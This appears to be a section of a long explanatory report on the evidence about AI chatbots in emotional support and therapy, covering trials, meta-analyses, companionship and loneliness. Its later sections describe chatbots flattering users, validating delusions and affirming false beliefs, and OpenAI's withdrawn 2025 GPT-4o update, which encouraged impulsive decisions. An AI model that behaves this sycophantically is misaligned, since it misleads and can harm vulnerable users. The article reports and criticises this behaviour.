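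The team also tested why some messages worked better. Adding or removing lines such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing exercise or a practical next step, helped whether they came from a person or an AI. That could explain the result for sadness, since someone angry about a dirty kitchen can do something about it, while someone in mourning often can't. But these were single messages, and the human writers were not professionals.

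UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which participants wrote at least 80 words about a work incident that had angered them and rated their annoyance from 1 to 7. They then chatted live with a bot that had those details. Some believed they were talking to Emily Carter, a human expert with a profile photo, while others knew she was a bot. Anger fell in every group. Since everyone chatted with a bot, some of the fall may have come from writing the incident down or from time passing.

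*Managing Anger* (2026), the paper behind the experiment, is about combining emotional validation with reappraisal, which means finding a less upsetting way to interpret an event. UCLA Anderson Review concluded that bots that start with empathy might help reduce anger at work. This seems to conflict with the Manchester result, but validation may matter more in a conversation, where it can make someone willing to consider the suggestion that follows.

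### Scoring whole therapy sessions

Therapists already use the Cognitive Therapy Scale to rate full sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people learn to identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and his colleagues used the scale in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that 65 students with mild or moderate problems, such as worrying or fear of giving presentations, each had one 30-minute session with a chatbot. The sessions averaged 49 messages. A second AI model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot when to move from getting acquainted to analysing the problem, trying a technique and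 closing. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts.

The chatbot reached the 40-point threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions, and its adjusted average was 38.1. Human practitioners in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3. When the researchers counted only the six best-conducted human studies, the difference between the chatbot and the practitioners was no longer statistically significant.

The chatbot beat the human practitioners at general skills such as communicating empathy and working collaboratively. It was worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding the person to their own insights and adapting techniques to them. For example, two students might dread giving presentations, one because she once froze in front of a class and the other because he thinks his accent makes him sound stupid. Both may welcome a sympathetic reply and a plan for gradual practice, but the second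 also needs help testing his belief about his accent. Adapting to that difference is closer to attunement than using a warm tone.

The raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, and the scale was designed for audio or video recordings. The human scores came from other studies with other clients. These weaknesses make the comparison with therapists uncertain, but they don't explain why the same chatbot did much better in some sessions than in others. That variation suggests that the chatbot's reliability is limited.

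In an earlier comparison, clinicians rated text-based CBT by a psychiatrist and by ChatGPT. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports that the psychiatrist consistently scored better. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists*, 29 percent of raters considered the psychiatrist highly effective, compared with under 10 percent for ChatGPT. ChatGPT did about as well at understanding the patient's inner world but seemed more rigid and impersonal. Hardesty's *Can AI Be Your Therapist?* (2025) also describes research in which language models did worse than people at building rapport.

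Adding software around a model can change how it performs. Limbic, a company that sells mental health AI, built a layer of clinical reasoning that guides a general-purpose model through a session. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 227 people. Each had a live session with a plain model, a model with the added layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two expert clinicians then scored anonymous transcripts without knowing which type of session each came from.

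Models with the layer scored 43 percent higher than plain ones and outscored the human therapists on every skill, including guided discovery, which Herbener's chatbot had difficulty with. About 74 percent of these models' sessions scored higher than 90 percent of the human sessions. Participants rated the AI and the therapists about equally.

The company was testing its own product, but the blind scoring makes the result hard to dismiss. The layer also improved GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 by similar amounts, so the earlier weakness came at least partly from how engineers set the models up. A single session still doesn't show whether anyone gets better, as Herbener also says of his own study.

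### Reading voices and faces

All of these sessions were judged from text, whereas a nurse who sees a patient go quiet is interpreting the patient's face and silence. AI can now read posed expressions in still photographs fairly well. In a 2025 study, Benjamin Nelson and colleagues showed 672 such photographs to three general-purpose models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did about as well as people, although the models often misread fear.

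Actors posing for such pictures make their feelings obvious, which people in daily life often do not. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are not. A program that recognises every scowl would therefore miss most anger. More training on photographs can't fix this, because the face doesn't show the missing information.

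Recognizing emotion in natural speech is also difficult. In a 2025 contest at Interspeech, a conference on speech technology, teams built systems to sort podcast clips into eight emotional categories. The best systems scored a little over 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correct labels came from human listeners, who often disagreed, so even a very good system would not score close to 1.

Context helps with both problems. In the video test by Hu and colleagues, the models had a whole situation to reason about, and they did worst on timing. Recognising an emotion is thus becoming less of an obstacle than deciding how to respond to it.

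### Trials that measured symptoms

Few early studies checked whether AI support improved people's mental health. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of 55 papers on language models in mental health care, found only four that measured treatment-related outcomes, and only two of those included diagnosed patients. Four larger randomised trials now provide better evidence.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Main result | Length |
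|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (2025) | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders | waiting list | symptoms fell more with the chatbot | 4 weeks of use, with a check at 8 weeks |
| Kai (2026) | 995 distressed students | group therapy; waiting list | anxiety fell more with AI than with either | 12 weeks, with a check 3 months later |
| Limbic Care (2026) | 540 adults with anxiety or depression | digital workbooks | similar overall improvement | 6 weeks |
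| Stockholm (2026) | 263 adults with social anxiety | human feedback; no feedback; waiting list | AI and human feedback gave similar results | 9 weeks |

Therabot is a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College trained on examples of good therapy. Trial participants could use it as much as they liked for four weeks, and it offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line if it detected suicidal thoughts (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025). The control group was on a waiting list (Cheng, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, 2026).

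Depression scores fell by about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waiting list. People on the waiting list therefore improved over 40 percent as much without the chatbot, which leaves a benefit of about 3.5 points attributable to Therabot. That figure combines the effects of the chatbot's words, of hoping to get better, and of having something to do every day.

In the Kai trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned students in Israel to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety scores on a 21-point questionnaire had fallen by 2.17 points more with AI than with group therapy, and by 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. A two-point drop is equivalent to having two of the questionnaire's seven symptoms on "several days" instead of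 "more than half the days".

Those two figures are almost the same, so group therapy did about as well as the waiting list. PsyPost confirms that it had no significant advantage for anxiety. The AI therefore beat a human treatment that wasn't working for anxiety in this trial. For depression, the AI beat the waiting list by 1.99 points but did not beat group therapy, according to Psychiatric News. Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ between the three groups.

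The students' improvements in anxiety and well-being were still present three months later, but Psychiatric News lists attrition at follow-up and reliance on self-reports as weaknesses. HCPLive notes that the lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai. The platform alerts a human support team when it detects acute distress, so the chatbot didn't work entirely alone.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a trial that compared Limbic Care, an app that talks people through CBT exercises, with digital workbooks covering similar material. People used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbooks and for 3.8 times as long, but symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups. Those who used the app's personalised features did better, but they chose to use them and may have been more motivated to begin with.

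Keeping people involved is still useful, since they can't benefit from the parts of a course they skip. So et al. (2026) added AI feedback to an online CBT course and found that the odds of taking part in a given week were 1.23 times as high. That would raise participation from 60 percent to about 65 percent, for example. People who switched on empathic feedback were much more likely to stick with the course, while advice had no significant link with adherence. But people who switch on extra features may be those who would have finished anyway.

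### Human and AI feedback in the same course

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) is the most direct comparison of AI with human therapists. Participants in a nine-week online CBT course got written feedback on their homework each week from either an AI or one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of them the truth about who wrote it and, with an ethics board's approval, told the other half the opposite.

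Social anxiety scores started at around 40 and fell to about 28 with AI feedback and about 26 with feedback from therapists, so the AI group improved about 86 percent as much as the therapist group. Neither the actual author of the feedback nor the stated one measurably affected symptoms, side effects or how close participants felt to the writer. One recipient of AI feedback replied that the therapist had chosen the right profession. Before the course, about three in four participants had expected better results from a human.

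The trial was too small to prove that the two are equal. If the six groups were the same size, about 88 people received AI feedback and 88 received human feedback. Assuming that individual scores spread by 13 points, the uncertainty is:

- standard error of the difference: 13 × √(2 ÷ 88) = about 2 points
- plausible range: 2 ± 3.9, or from 2 points in AI's favour to 6 in the therapists' favour

A six-point loss would be large, nearly half of the 14-point improvement with therapists. The study's leader, Per Carlbring, plans a larger trial to test whether the two are equivalent.

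The labels may also have had little effect because participants did not believe them. Most leaned towards thinking an AI had written their feedback, including many who had a human therapist. This makes the trial a weaker test of the label effect that Rubin and colleagues found in ratings of empathy.

The course itself may also have produced most of the improvement, since participants were following a self-help book with a well-established treatment and the feedback was an addition. If people who got no feedback improved almost as much, similar results from AI and human feedback would show little about either. The study is also a limited test of attunement, because a weekly comment on homework leaves much less room for noticing a change of mood than an hour face to face.

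None of these four trials compared a chatbot alone with individual therapy from a human therapist. Until one does, the evidence that AI can replace a therapist is limited to session scores and comparisons with weaker alternatives.

### What the combined trials show

Meta-analyses combine the results of many trials. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, found 39 randomised trials, up to October 2025, that tested any kind of chatbot for depression or anxiety. Other reviews covered narrower groups of trials. The table gives the benefit as a standardised mean difference, with the plausible range in brackets. A minus sign means the control group did better.

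| Chatbots reviewed | Compared with | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots (20 trials) | various | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| AI-based CBT chatbots (10 trials for depression, 8 for anxiety) | various | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Chatbots for university students (3 trials for depression, 4 for anxiety) | little or no support | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
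| Chatbots for university students (2 trials) | another chatbot | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) | no reliable benefit |

The first row comes from Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, the second from *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, and the last two from *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*.

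A difference of 0.21 is small. A random person with a chatbot would have about a 56 percent chance of being less depressed than a random person without one, compared with 50 percent if the chatbot did nothing. Blinded raters found AI's replies more empathic than health professionals' by 0.87, a difference about four times as large. Part of the gap arises because the two numbers measure different things and words are easier to improve than moods. Still, these trials suggest that a large lead in empathy ratings does not produce a similarly large benefit in treatment.

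Even the 0.21 is uncertain. Yesil reports that a stricter method of combining the trials widened the plausible range to include zero. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, only two had a low risk, and few followed people for more than three months. The generative chatbots scored higher for empathy than chatbots with fixed scripts, but people did not feel a stronger therapeutic bond with them than with other conversational programs.

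The reviews disagree about chatbots' effect on anxiety, partly because they include different trials and controls. Kai and Therabot both reduced it. A reasonable conclusion is that the benefit over doing nothing is often real but modest, and that it tends to shrink when the control group gets something useful to do.

Both trials in the last row of the table compared MYLO, a program that asks people questions about their problems, with a version of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot from 1966. MYLO had no reliable advantage. Neither program is generative, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that typing one's troubles to a very simple machine can be a hard treatment to improve on.

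### Companions and loneliness

Therapy ends after some weeks, but people can keep a chatbot as a companion for years. In 2025 OpenAI and MIT published a trial in which about 980 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, such as personal topics or everyday tasks.

*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an account of the research, suggests that ChatGPT may ease loneliness. But participants socialised less with other people and grew more dependent on the chatbot, especially if they spent more time on it. The research had no comparison group without ChatGPT, so the change in loneliness could reflect the season or something else in participants' lives.

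The findings about heavy use are harder to interpret because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but the participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship has just ended might see fewer friends, feel lonelier and chat until midnight, so heavy use would go with loneliness and less time with friends even if the chatbot did no harm. Long evenings with ChatGPT might also replace evenings with friends. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to more or less use could separate the two explanations.

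*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who texted a randomly chosen human peer each day became less lonely over time, while people who talked to a highly supportive chatbot did not. The peers were presumably not experts at sympathy, so skill with words is unlikely to explain the difference. A stranger can become a friend, has a life to ask about, and may need some support in return.

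Petrova (2026) reports in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* that companions that imitate emotional intelligence can improve a user's mental health but also harm their relationships with people. Both effects were stronger in augmented reality, which shows the companion in the user's surroundings. This suggests that the harm did not come from the companion seeming artificial, because making it more lifelike should then have reduced the harm.

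Sarah Walker of Durham University, who worked on the Manchester study of anger and fear, said a chatbot's part is over once it suggests a walk, but with people, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it." A robot that could go for walks might provide some of what a friend does. But it would not be a person who had chosen to spend the afternoon that way, and Perry thinks that choice gives empathy its meaning.

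The chatbot replies supportively, but people need a relationship to become less lonely, and it does not supply one. This part of the evidence fits neither a limit on conversational ability nor a simple preference for humans. The lack of a relationship may be the most durable of the emotional limits, though the evidence for it comes from short studies of chatbots that mostly wait for the user to write first.

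### When agreement is the wrong response

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him threats by switching their porch light on and off. If it replied, "That sounds terrifying, and you're right to trust your instincts," he would feel understood and cared for. A good psychiatric nurse would respond to his fear without confirming the threats, and would ask how he had been sleeping and whether anyone was with him. The chatbot's reply might well get a higher rating for perceived empathy than the nurse's, especially from him.

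This tendency to agree too much is called sycophancy. It can come from training, when developers reward the replies that people like. Users often like agreement, so a system trained on their approval learns to agree, even with people whose beliefs are harming them. Language models have encouraged users' delusions in this way.

Warmth seems to make the problem worse. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your chatbot doesn't care about you. That's the good news* summarises research in which models tuned to sound warmer became more likely to affirm users' false beliefs, particularly when the users expressed sadness. Sad people are also the most likely to want comfort, so these models are more likely to fail when attunement matters most.

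Professionals notice these failures when they read whole conversations. In research described by Asianet Newsable, seven trained peer counsellors held counselling sessions with AI systems, and three licensed clinical psychologists reviewed selected transcripts. The psychologists found generic advice that ignored the person's circumstances, AI systems that steered conversations too forcefully, and replies that reinforced harmful beliefs. Because they read only selected transcripts, the study does not show how often such failures happen.

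SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues, who narrowed 3,137 papers to 119 on the mental health harms of language model chatbots and identified 22 types of harm. They concluded that nobody yet knows how often sycophancy occurs or how much it affects users.

Standard therapy scales can miss the problem of chatbots that affirm too much. Herbener told Dolan that challenging a client's beliefs is often important for change, and that the scales may need additions to account for such chatbots. A therapist who scored well on warmth but never disagreed with clients would be unusual, so the scales' designers had little reason to test for that combination.

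### What developers changed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a few days after releasing it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

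OpenAI went further in October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians on how ChatGPT should respond to psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance on AI. It reported that the updated GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer poor replies. Such large improvements from a change in training make it hard to argue that harmful agreement is built into the technology.

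However, the company was evaluating its own product, and it assessed the replies rather than what later happened to the people who read them. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Developers therefore lack a fully agreed standard to train towards, and some of the remaining error may reflect disagreement among experts.

Small failure rates matter because so many people use these systems. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week.

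Human review is another safeguard. In the Stockholm trial, a licensed psychologist read every piece of AI feedback before it went out and did not need to change any of it. About 88 people received AI feedback for nine weeks, for a total of up to roughly 790 messages. That many messages without a mistake gives 95 percent confidence that the rate of serious errors was below about 0.4 percent for that course and those patients. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such messages.

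Carlbring's next idea is to have AI write a first draft for a psychologist to approve, so that each psychologist can help more people. In *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences*, Sidik (2026) reports that the psychologist Amit Goldenberg suggests the reverse for helplines. Volunteers sometimes freeze and end a call when the conversation turns dark, and an AI could suggest what to say while the caller keeps talking to a person.
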